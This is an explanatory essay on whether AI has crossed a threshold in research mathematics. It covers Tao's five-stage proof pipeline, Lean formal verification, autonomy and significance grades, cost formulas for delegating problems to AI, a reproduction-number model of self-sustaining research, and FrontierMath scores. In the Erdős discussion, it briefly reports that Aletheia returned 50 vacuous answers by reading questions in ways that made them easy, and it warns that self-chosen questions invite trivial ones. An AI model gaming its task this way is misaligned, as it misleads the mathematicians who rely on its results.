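# Has AI crossed a threshold in research mathematics, and how could one tell?

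## What research mathematics consists of, and what a threshold claim must specify

Research mathematicians try to answer open questions about numbers, shapes, equations and more abstract structures. They do this with proofs, which are arguments showing that a statement must hold in every case, not only in the cases someone has tried. Computers have long helped with the calculations, but people found nearly all of the arguments. That changed in 2026, when AI systems proved many results that mathematicians had sought for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers thin out along the number line.

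Observers have disagreed about whether AI has crossed a threshold in mathematics, and much of the disagreement comes from loose wording. "Doing mathematics" covers several kinds of work, and the claim that AI can do it leaves out how often it succeeds, how much it costs and how much people help. A capability threshold is a level of ability, specified in those terms, above which something new becomes possible. Whether AI has reached one depends first on which kind of work is meant.

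### The work around a proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research as a test for AI systems (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *First Proof*, divides mathematical research into three components: creating and selecting questions, which shapes the field; developing theories for approaching those questions, which includes inventing definitions and frameworks; and finding answers and proving them correct. The ten questions test only the third component, which the mathematicians consider the best-specified and most measurable.

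Their example of the rest is the Poincaré conjecture, a question from 1904 about which three-dimensional spaces are topologically equivalent to a sphere. Grigori Perelman proved it, but only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a process that describes how such objects change. An AI system given the conjecture along with Thurston's and Hamilton's ideas would face a much easier test than one given the conjecture alone. Choosing even small questions takes skill. Most of the ten come from lemmas, the intermediate steps of larger works, and the group note that recognising those lemmas as the crucial steps took significant effort.

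Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives a more detailed account of what answering questions involves. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay that grew out of a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, starts from the goal an outsider might name, which is to solve as many open problems as possible. Tao revises the goal each time it allows something mathematicians would not want, and ends with a pipeline of five stages.

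1. Someone generates a proof. If that were the whole goal, wrong proofs would count too, and mathematicians with a public email address already receive a steady stream of purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Someone verifies it. A verified proof can still be one that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI system.
3. Someone communicates it. Tao finds AI-written mathematics close to flawless in grammar but inclined to dwell on trivialities and hurry past the novel steps. Very smooth writing has a cost of its own, because the awkward passages in a human proof show the reader where the author struggled and where to slow down.
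4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it. They come to understand the proof, fit it into their field and use it in their own work. Authors and their tools can encourage this but cannot do it for them.
5. The field canonicalizes it. Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one and put it in the textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest stage and the most valuable. Engineers and physicists, he told the congress, want the textbooks and will not dig through recent journal papers, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

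The pipeline begins with existing open problems and leaves out where they come from. It also leaves out theory building, which Tao stresses matters at least as much as problem solving. Generating a proof is therefore one stage of problem solving, which is itself one component of research.

For a long time mathematicians could ignore this, because the goals of the subject advanced together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique on the way, students learned it, and a community formed around it. The number of solved problems could therefore serve as a rough measure of progress on the other goals too. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao said, for example, that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new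 connection between distant areas. Twenty-five leading mathematicians wrote in a September 2026 open letter that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, as Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reported. If the letter is right, a famous proof from an AI system is strong evidence about proof generation but much weaker evidence about the other stages, which must be measured separately.

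### Open problems, benchmarks and formal proofs

An open problem is a question with no known solution in the literature at the time someone sets it. A published solution can go unnoticed, so a problem may be considered open after it has been solved. Paul Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician, left behind many problems, and an online database tracks which remain open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Google's Gemini model found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled one of them, number 1089. Gemini's contribution was useful, but it consisted of finding an existing solution.

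A related problem is contamination, in which a question's solution, or much of it, was in the model's training data. Abouzaid and colleagues guarded against it by choosing questions whose answers had never appeared online or in a talk. Testing the questions on models still carried some risk. The group switched off the setting that shares conversations for training, but knew that Google would still keep the conversations for three days and OpenAI for thirty.

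A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score different AI systems under the same rules. Once the best systems all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer informative. Research problems are hard to turn into benchmarks. A question can have several correct proofs, so an expert has to read each answer, and a typical mathematician might create and answer only a few suitable questions a year. The *First Proof* group declined to call their ten questions a benchmark because ten are too few and they had set no formal grading scheme.

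Formal proofs remove part of the grading burden because they are written in a language that a computer program can check step by step. Most of the recent AI work uses the language Lean, whose users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. The need for such checking predates AI. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees of the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it. Formalizing the proof took about 20 work-years, according to The Indian Express. In September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude formalized a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

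A small example from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* shows what the checking involves. The statement is that if *n* is even, then *m* × *n* is even for any whole number *m*. A number *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The Lean proof introduces *m*, *n* and *k*. It then gives *m* × *k* as the number whose double should equal *m* × *n*, replaces *n* with 2*k*, and calls an algebra routine to confirm that *m* × 2*k* = 2 × (*m* × *k*). After each line, Lean displays what the author has established and what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, the kernel, the part of Lean that does the final checking, accepts the proof.

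According to Lean's official reference manual, when Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in whatever the file imports. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of an argument, but a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem will expose it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can define the statement 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean and give it a name without proving it.

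The kernel cannot check that a formal statement means what its readers take it to mean. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library in which the term "IsPrime" covers only primes greater than 3. Lean would correctly accept a proof that every such number leaves remainder 1 or 5 on division by 6, but a reader who assumed the term covered all primes would wrongly conclude that the result holds for 2 and 3. How much this matters depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only positive whole numbers, addition, powers and equality, so a person can quickly inspect its formal statement. Guu's own theorem links the Monster, the largest of the sporadic finite simple groups, to a function that classifies elliptic curves, and its definitions are in two code repositories too large for anyone to inspect quickly.

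Mathlib's maintainers have already checked its formal statements of two famous problems, Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI reported that independent mathematicians passed it through several proof checkers within a day of its release, long before anyone could explain how it works. Test-makers often have to translate problems into formal statements themselves, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces most defects in formal benchmarks to this step. If someone drops a hypothesis or writes "natural numbers" instead of "integers", the benchmark rewards a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

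Acceptance also does not settle whether a proof was worth having. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes a project that Maryna Viazovska and the student Sidharth Hariharan began in 2024 to formalize Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions. While volunteers were still working on it, the company Math Inc. finished the formalization with its AI system Gauss. Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning, called the formalization "close to worthless" on its own, since nobody had doubted the theorem. The volunteers had wanted to understand the argument better and to build libraries that later projects could use. The project was complete as a benchmark task, but much of the work toward those aims remained, and Math Inc. has since promised to help the volunteers revise the code.

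### A claim with eight blanks

Tao's essay also offers a template for making claims about AI ability comparable, which he calls the AI Capability Conjecture: by some date, some AI tools will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics, at some expense, with some human supervision, some success rate and some level of correctness and quality. Each of the eight uses of "some" is a free parameter, and different choices yield different conjectures. Tao argues that mathematicians could carry on as before if even the weak versions were false, but will find it very hard to keep their present culture and practices if the strongest are true.

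A bet from March 2025 specifies most of what a threshold claim must. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, wagered that by March 2030 the best models would write papers in number theory as good as those then appearing in the *Annals*, the field's most selective journal. The models would get $100,000 of computing per paper but no detailed mathematical guidance (Besiroglu, 2025, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*). The mathematician Daniel Litt took the other side at odds of 3 to 1 and is also the judge. In February 2026 Litt wrote that he now expected to lose (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026).

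Litt's summary of the bet differs from Besiroglu's, even though both had money on the question and had thought about it harder than most people. Litt speaks of papers comparable to "the best few" of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. The *Annals* publishes far more than a few papers a year, so Litt's bar for quality is higher, and a human expert need not cost $100,000.

Changing only the level of human supervision that a claim assumes can turn it from settled to undecided. In February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that commercial AI systems were undoubtedly useful to mathematicians, but that it was unclear how well those systems could solve research questions "without an expert in the loop".

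Predictions differ just as much over the task. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced a temporary move to Google DeepMind, told the congress that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Freiberger and Thomas's *ICM 2026* (2026) reports that he included making conjectures and insightful definitions, so his prediction covers all three components of research. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), published a month later, held that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", but credited them with stunning results at the level of PhD researchers. The essay predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its estimate of AI's ability to prove theorems is out of date. But experienced mathematicians do much besides proving, and if the essay's comparison is with the whole job,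 one more proof does not refute it.

Commentators disagree about the quality of the Riemann proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, does not count it as mathematics and compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something shareable and intelligible that gives people insight.

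Both objections can hold even if the code has no errors. Yates can be right about finding correct proofs while Cheng, De Toffoli and Duede are right that people have so far gained little understanding from this one. But if the definition of "proof" requires understanding, then "AI can prove hard theorems" is automatically false until someone understands the result, which hides a real change in what machines can do. It is clearer to keep the words "proof" and "understanding" separate, and to ask both whether a proof is correct and whether mathematicians understand it.

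Much of the evidence does not fill in Tao's blanks. Tao complains that developers announce successes and keep quiet about failures, and that they often do not disclose the number of attempts, the computing used, the human scaffolding or the overlap with earlier literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) observes that AI's ability varies across areas of mathematics, so the field matters too. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that a checked proof establishes only a formal result. The result's novelty, its significance and the human share in it need separate evidence. Figures on how many mathematicians use AI do not fill in the blanks either. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) rightly separates the question of whether AI can do mathematical research from the question of how far mathematicians already use it.

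### Four candidate thresholds

Filling in the blanks defines a level of ability. To call that level a threshold, one must also say what becomes possible above it. People usually seem to mean one of four things.

1. Useful help to an expert. A mathematician with an AI system gets further, or gets there sooner, than the same mathematician without one. The expert still chooses the question and judges every suggestion. Abouzaid and colleagues had this level in mind when they listed literature searches, error checks, computer code and a partner to bounce ideas off.

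2. Unaided solution of a publishable open problem. The system receives a problem that nobody has solved, gets no mathematical guidance and returns a proof that a journal would print. One clean success is enough, so the success rate hardly matters. What matters is whether the problem was really open and the help really absent. On this test the Riemann hypothesis is not a clean case. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on it with Claude, chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem before the model supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

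3. Solution more cheaply or more reliably than experts. No single triumph can establish this. It takes a count of the failures, the full bill and a comparison with people on similar problems. The human side of that comparison is hard to get, because mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts and their salaries also pay for teaching. The bet between Besiroglu and Litt belongs mostly here.

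4. Self-sustaining delegation. Delegation means handing a research task to an AI system and using what comes back without redoing the work. It sustains itself when finished work supplies enough worthwhile next tasks, and usable enough results, to continue without people adding either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a threshold for AI research in a similar way, by whether gains reproduce themselves and not by a level of intelligence.

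The definition of self-sustaining delegation depends heavily on the word "worthwhile". *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes one notion of autonomous discovery as a system that pursues whatever scores as interesting by its own criteria. Such a system could produce a separate "AI mathematics" that people already know or do not care about, and it might run forever without delivering anything a mathematician would want. According to Freiberger and Thomas, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told an audience at the congress that mathematicians prove things because they are interesting, and that a result is interesting "because it has a story".

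These thresholds need not be crossed in a fixed order. A system could solve every problem people give it for less than any expert would charge, yet do nothing once they stop supplying problems. Delegation could also become self-sustaining but cost more than any university would pay. A claim of self-sustaining delegation must also specify who has to be able to use the results, a parameter missing from Tao's template. Another AI system may be able to build on a formal proof as soon as the kernel accepts it, while mathematicians may need years to understand the same proof, so delegation could sustain itself among machines well before it did so for people.

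## When delegation would pay, and when it would sustain itself

Most of the published evidence on AI in mathematics concerns single results, so it helps to grade those consistently before asking what a long series of them would cost or lead to.

### Grading a single result

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed two scales modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The first measures autonomy. At level H, people produce the core mathematics and use AI for minor jobs, such as literature searches or routine proofs they could have written themselves. At level C, people and AI both contribute something essential. At level A, AI produces the core mathematics without essential human help.

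The second scale measures significance. Level 0 is an exercise for an olympiad or a PhD student, and Level 1 is a new result too minor for a professional paper. Level 2 covers anything publishable in a reputable journal. Level 3 is work for one of the top five general journals, and Level 4 is a once-in-a-generation breakthrough. Feng and colleagues made Level 2 very broad to avoid ranking human mathematicians, and they warn against taking a grade of A2 as a sign that AI has caught up with people.

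Their own A2 result concerns eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry. Feng and two other mathematicians had calculated some of these constants but could not find a general formula. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia drafts, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. It found a formula using methods from a field unfamiliar to the three mathematicians. The agent produced all the mathematics, although people wrote the final paper.

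Feng and colleagues give a lower grade, A1, to Aletheia's solution of Erdős problem 1051. In 1980, Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham asked about the sum of the fractions 1/(*a*ₙ × *a*ₙ₊₁), where *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on are a sequence of whole numbers. The answer, as *LeanMarathon* (2026) summarises it, is that the sum must be irrational if the sequence grows fast enough. Aletheia proved this alone. Mathematicians then worked with Aletheia and another Gemini system to generalise the argument. Feng and colleagues grade the resulting paper C2, which is one level higher for significance and one level lower for autonomy.

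Both of the A grades cover only the work done after someone has posed the question. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) apply the same scales to eight early results from their own system, five of them essentially autonomous. They note that autonomy here means generating the argument once people have prepared the problem. A system could therefore earn the highest grade on both scales without choosing a question. The grades also leave out failures. Several of the DeepMind papers came out of a wider benchmarking effort in which Aletheia made no autonomous progress on most problems.

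### When delegation pays

Suppose that someone gives an AI system a large number of open problems and allows it one attempt at each. Let *a* be the cost of an attempt, *c* the share of attempts that return a candidate solution, *v* the cost of checking one candidate, and *p* the chance that an attempt ends in a usable result. A usable result then takes 1/*p* attempts on average. If a person would spend *h* to get a comparable result, delegation pays when

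(*a* + *c* × *v*) / *p* < *h*.

The formula is illustrative, but most of its parts have been published. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate and compares the result with the cost of hiring an expert. It has no term for checking, and it assumes that a qualified expert nearly always succeeds. That is reasonable for exam questions, but research mathematicians often fail, so *h* has to include the time they spend on problems they never solve.

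The condition stays the same if the person plans to do the work whenever the AI fails. The total for trying the AI first is then *a* + *c* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × *h*, which is less than *h* exactly when the inequality above holds. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, uses a similar sum, with *c* = 1 because an expert reviews every output. Reviewing and redoing the work can use up most of the gain. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that OpenAI announced models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, while *GDPval*'s estimate for GPT-5, including review and repairs, was 1.12 to 1.39 times.

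An automatic checker removes most of this burden. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 open conjectures chosen by Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of Erdős problems. Every solution had to be a Lean proof, so *v* is close to zero. With a limit of $300 per attempt, the best system solved 3%, which gives a cost of at most about $300/0.03 = $10,000 per solution. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that would buy 100 hours of a mathematician's time. Most of these problems have had decades of attention, and Bloom chose only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, so delegation probably pays here. However, the AI's cost should be compared with the human cost of solving the same problems that it solved. Those may be the easiest on the list, in which case using the average human cost for the whole list would make the AI look cheaper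 than it is.

Expert checking adds to the cost of each usable answer. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open in the database. It returned 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians found that 13 of them correctly answered the question Erdős meant. The share of attempts that produced something to check, *c*, was therefore about 0.30, and the share that produced a usable answer, *p*, was about 0.019. On average, each usable answer took about 54 attempts and 16 checks. If a check takes an expert ten hours at $100 an hour, checking alone costs about $16,000 per usable answer.

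Even that figure depends on what counts as usable. *From Solvers to Research* warns that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 answers were already in the literature. Aletheia found published solutions to five of the problems and rediscovered published solutions to four more. Only four answers were new, and two of those solved only part of a problem. That is 53 checks for each new result, and the experts judged that none of the four would make a paper by itself.

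The experts could give a clear verdict on 200 of the candidates. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and another 50 correct but vacuous, usually because Aletheia had interpreted the question in a way that made it easy. A proof checker would have rejected the 137 at once, but it would have caught the 50 only if someone had first stated the intended question in formal language.

When attempts cost far less than expert checking, the most important number is *c*/*p*, the number of candidates an expert must read for each usable result. Zámečník and colleagues ran their system, Bolzano, on about 3,800 open problems taken from research papers. It flagged 485 answers as promising, and they estimate, partly from AI assessments, that 214 were right, which would be only 2.3 checks per result. For one group of 420 problems, from papers accepted at a leading computer science conference, they count only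 the results they had checked carefully and confirmed with the papers' authors, which were four of the 41 flagged. A system that detects its own failures can be more useful than one that solves slightly more problems, and Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept that trade.

A user could also save time by not checking at all. In Lijo's model, this makes sense when the error rate is below the average time needed to find an error, divided by the extra time lost if the error is missed instead of repaired at once. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, the cutoff is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is this reliable would take 352 checked answers without an error. In mathematics, a missed error can waste much more than ten hours because later proofs may rest on it, and the tolerable error rate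 falls as that loss grows.

### When delegation sustains itself

The cost condition assumes a supply of problems. The idea that a machine might supply its own goes back at least to Turing (1950). *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* compares a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows. Turing suggested that most minds produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few develop a single idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" in the same sense.

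The same arithmetic can describe research. Suppose that each usable result raises *k* worthwhile new questions, that the system solves each of them with probability *p*, and that a solution is good enough to build on with probability *u*. On average, one result then leads to

*R* = *k* × *p* × *u*

further results. *R* is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. If it is below 1, each generation of results is smaller than the last and the work dies out. If it stays above 1, the work can continue without people adding questions or results.

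If *k* = 5 and *u* = 0.8, then *p* = 0.03 gives *R* = 0.12. Each starting result leads on average to 1 + 0.12 + 0.12² + … = 1/(1 − *R*), or about 1.14 results, counting itself. A hundred would therefore lead to about 14 more before the work stopped. With *p* = 0.3, *R* is 1.2, so each generation is on average a fifth larger than the one before. The tenth generation after a hundred starting results would contain about 620.

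For these values of *k* and *u*, the dividing line is at *p* = 0.25. A rise in a benchmark score from 24% to 26% would cross that line, though it would look like routine progress. On average, each starting result yields 5 in total at *p* = 0.2 and 25 at *p* = 0.24. Above 0.25, the average total grows without limit while the three terms stay constant, but a line of work can still die out by chance. If every result raises exactly five questions and the outcomes are independent, a line of work with *R* = 1.2 that starts from a single result has about a 62% chance of dying out. Starting from ten results cuts the chance to under 1%.

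The values of *k* and *u* are invented, but the two values of *p* roughly match real trials. The best score on *FrontierMath Erdős* is 3%, and AI systems settled 147 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, or 30%, in *OEIS Open* (2026). But nobody can reach *R* = 1.2 simply by switching to the second kind of problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the significance of those conjectures as uncertain, so a switch that raised *p* might lower the number of worthwhile questions by as much or more.

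Averages can conceal this trade-off. Suppose half of the new questions are easy, and the system solves 55% of them, with 60% of those solutions worth building on. The other half are hard, and the system solves only 5% of them, but every solution is worth building on. Most of the solutions come from the easy half, so *R* is 5 × (0.55 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1)/2 = 0.95, and the work dies out. Using the simple averages, *p* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.8, would wrongly give *R* = 1.2 again. An estimate of *u* therefore has to come from the solutions that a system actually finds.

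### Excluding trivial questions

The term *k* is undefined until someone decides which questions count. Once a system has proved that *m* × *n* is even whenever *n* is even, it can generate the question of whether *m* × *n* + 2 is even, then *m* × *n* + 4, and so on forever. Each question is new in the sense that nobody has bothered to write it down, and the system can solve every one, using each answer to prove the next. If it poses two such questions after every result, *R* is 2, even though the results add nothing to mathematics.

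Counting finished papers would not solve the problem. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated science, reports that systems can produce a research paper for as little as $15 but cannot reliably judge whether its contents are new. A filter has to apply to the questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes one attempt, an agent for studying societal problems with public data. Its procedure for writing questions is meant to avoid those whose answers follow from the definitions. In mathematics, a stricter filter could use the significance scale that Feng and colleagues proposed and count a question only if experts expect its answer to reach Level 2.

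The people or programs that apply the filter should be independent of the system that writes the questions. Aletheia gave 50 vacuous answers even though it could only interpret its questions, not replace them. A system that chose its own questions would have far more opportunity to pick easy ones. Duplicate questions also need to be removed, because two results that suggest the same next question supply only one.

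The filter for *u* is different because a correct theorem may be a dead end, and the useful part of a paper may not be a theorem. Bessis says in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the real innovation in one of his preprints was its new language, especially two definitions, and that this language later appeared in a 700-page book. Errors can also lower *u*. Clark calculates in *Automating AI Research* that the accuracy of an alignment technique would fall from 99.9% to about 95% after 50 generations of AI systems building their successors, and to about 61% after 500. Formal proofs largely avoid this kind of decay, since Lean checks the last proof in a chain as strictly as the first, but a badly chosen definition can still spoil everything that depends on it.

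### Published models of self-sustaining research

Self-sustaining delegation in mathematics appears to have no standard definition, and the *R* defined above is only an illustration. The closest published models are of research on AI itself, where a successful project can improve the system that carries out the next one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define "self-sustaining acceleration" as a state in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps them find improvements. Economists measure the strength of such a link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1%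 change in another. Progress accelerates by itself when the combined elasticity of the two loops exceeds 1.

In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues find that for progress to speed up, a one-unit rise in AI capability, on an index built from benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, though rising. These estimates do not apply directly to mathematics. Their condition is stricter than *R* above 1 because it requires progress to speed up, whereas a line of mathematical work could continue at a steady pace. It is also looser because it allows a constant human workforce, which could include people who choose every research question.

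*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines a measure closer to a reproduction number. It multiplies the strength of the feedback from better AI to later research by the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and deployment, then divides the result by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A value above 1 means small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next.

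Three results from that model carry over to mathematics. First, rapid progress is not evidence that *R* is above 1, because more money or computing can also produce it. If people feed in ten times as many questions, they will get roughly ten times as many theorems with *R* unchanged. Second, *R* can fall back below 1 as easy opportunities run out, so an estimate from the first generation of results may be too high for the fifth. Third, *R* can be above 1 for several fields together even if it is below 1 for each alone. Suppose that each result in either of two fields leads, on average, to 0.6 further results in its own field and 0.5 in the other. Studying either field alone would give an *R* of 0.6, but *R* for the pair is 1.1.

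The surviving fraction in that model shows that people can slow research even when they supply no questions. If each usable result needs 16 expert checks of ten hours each, as in the Erdős example, a department with 1,000 spare hours a year could confirm about six results in that time. A higher *R* would only add to the results waiting to be checked.

Most working systems have not reached the stage where anyone could measure *R*. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that queued about 355 ideas, ran about 22 experiments and validated about 14 of the ideas. Its developers leave for future work the step of feeding those results into the next cycle. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) finds that such loops typically end in a score or a paper-like document, which other researchers have no established way to test or reuse. Most of these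 systems do machine-learning research. Mathematics has an advantage because Lean can validate a proof independently, but this doesn't ensure that other researchers will use the proof.

### Estimating the terms

Each term needs its own data, and for most of them the failures matter as much as the successes.

| Term | Data that would estimate it |
|---|---|
| *a*, cost of an attempt | Computing and staff costs for every attempt, including failures |
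| *c*, share returning a candidate | A complete log of attempts and of what each returned |
| *v*, cost of a check | Hours that checkers record for each candidate, including those they reject |
| *p*, chance of a usable result | Blind grading against a definition of "usable" fixed in advance |
| *h*, human cost | Time and pay of mathematicians who try similar problems, including those who fail |
| *k*, worthwhile new questions | The system's follow-up questions, without duplicates, mixed with human ones and rated by experts who do not know which are which |
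| *u*, chance of building on a solution | Later proofs that depend on it, or a trial in which only some copies of the system receive it |

For the cost condition, *p* can be estimated from any fixed set of problems that resembles the intended work. For *R*, *p* has to be estimated from the questions that earlier results raised, which may be easier or harder than problems a person compiled. Part of *u* is easy to collect, since a Lean file records which earlier theorems each proof uses. It does not record borrowed ideas, so counting dependencies would miss some of the influence that mathematicians value most.

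A more direct experiment would estimate *R* without measuring each term separately. Researchers could start a system from a fixed set of results, let it choose and solve its own questions for several generations, and ask outside experts to count the worthwhile, usable results in each. Dividing each generation's count by the previous one's gives an estimate of *R*. Several generations are necessary because the first may only use up the obvious corollaries.

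### Whether people must always supply the goals

Some researchers would object that the calculation leaves out purpose. They would argue that people must always be part of the process because people decide what is worthwhile. This objection mixes a claim about what AI can do now with a claim about what mathematics is for.

The claim about ability has some support. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026), a physics paper, argues that human steering should be an integral part of automated research. It warns that the ideas AI agents select rarely hold up when carried out, and that automated pipelines drift towards narrow studies that leave little to follow up. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* likewise reports that models still fail to identify what is interesting or useful.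 If these observations are right, *k* is low now, but they do not show that it must stay low. The essay *Math after AI* predicts that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed.

Well before the 2026 results, leading mathematicians expected this. In interviews that Epoch AI published when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, the Fields Medallists Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds both said that AI would eventually remove people from the process. Terence Tao thought that a long period of collaboration would have to come first. These were forecasts, and none of the three had data on how well AI chooses questions.

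Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, agrees with the 25 mathematicians' open letter that understanding is the main purpose of mathematics, and calls theorems the residue of the work. That claim would hold however much AI improved. On that view, no system could decide by itself that a line of research was succeeding.

The best reply is that setting a standing goal differs from choosing the next question. A foundation that pays for progress in number theory has set a goal, perhaps for a decade, but it does not choose the lemmas. Similarly, in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a person describes an area in a sentence or two, and the agent writes candidate questions and picks one. Delegation can therefore sustain itself while serving a purpose that people set. It no longer sustains itself if people have to return in every generation to discard bad questions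 or redefine success, because they are then supplying part of *k*. Hours of human direction per result would show how much a project depends on people.

This reply is compatible with Collas's view. Anyone who holds that view can count a solution as usable only when people understand it, which lowers *u* and makes it harder for *R* to exceed 1. *Math after AI* adds a practical reason to keep people involved even if machines could manage without them. Basic research often takes decades to prove useful, so nobody could quickly confirm that an artificial community of scholars was choosing its questions as well as a human one.

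## Exams with known answers: FrontierMath and similar tests

The quickest way to estimate *p*, the chance that an AI system solves a problem, is to give the system an exam. People who already know the answers write the questions, and a program marks the responses. The best-known such exam in advanced mathematics is FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the best score on its hardest tier rose from 6% to 98%, though part of the increase came from corrections to the exam.

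### How FrontierMath works

Expert mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and nearly all of the problems are unpublished, which helps keep them out of AI training data. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take days. The current version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Twelve are public samples. Scores are based on the rest, including 41 in Tier 4.

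A model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). It then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A program scores only the answer, awarding one point or none. Because a lucky guess would earn full marks, Epoch AI has reviewers check that the problems generally cannot be solved by shortcuts or pattern matching without understanding.

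OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see much of it. In the version used until June 2026, the company had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If this access had inflated the scores of OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the problems the company could see. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch AI had withheld. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that access inflated the model's score.

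### The scores and the June revision

The first Tier 4 scores were very low. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3%, while most leading models scored zero. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems (31%) in January 2026, beating the previous record of 19%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% two months later.

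Epoch AI then revised the exam. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new version in June and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%. GPT-6 Astra set the latest record with 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems, according to OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

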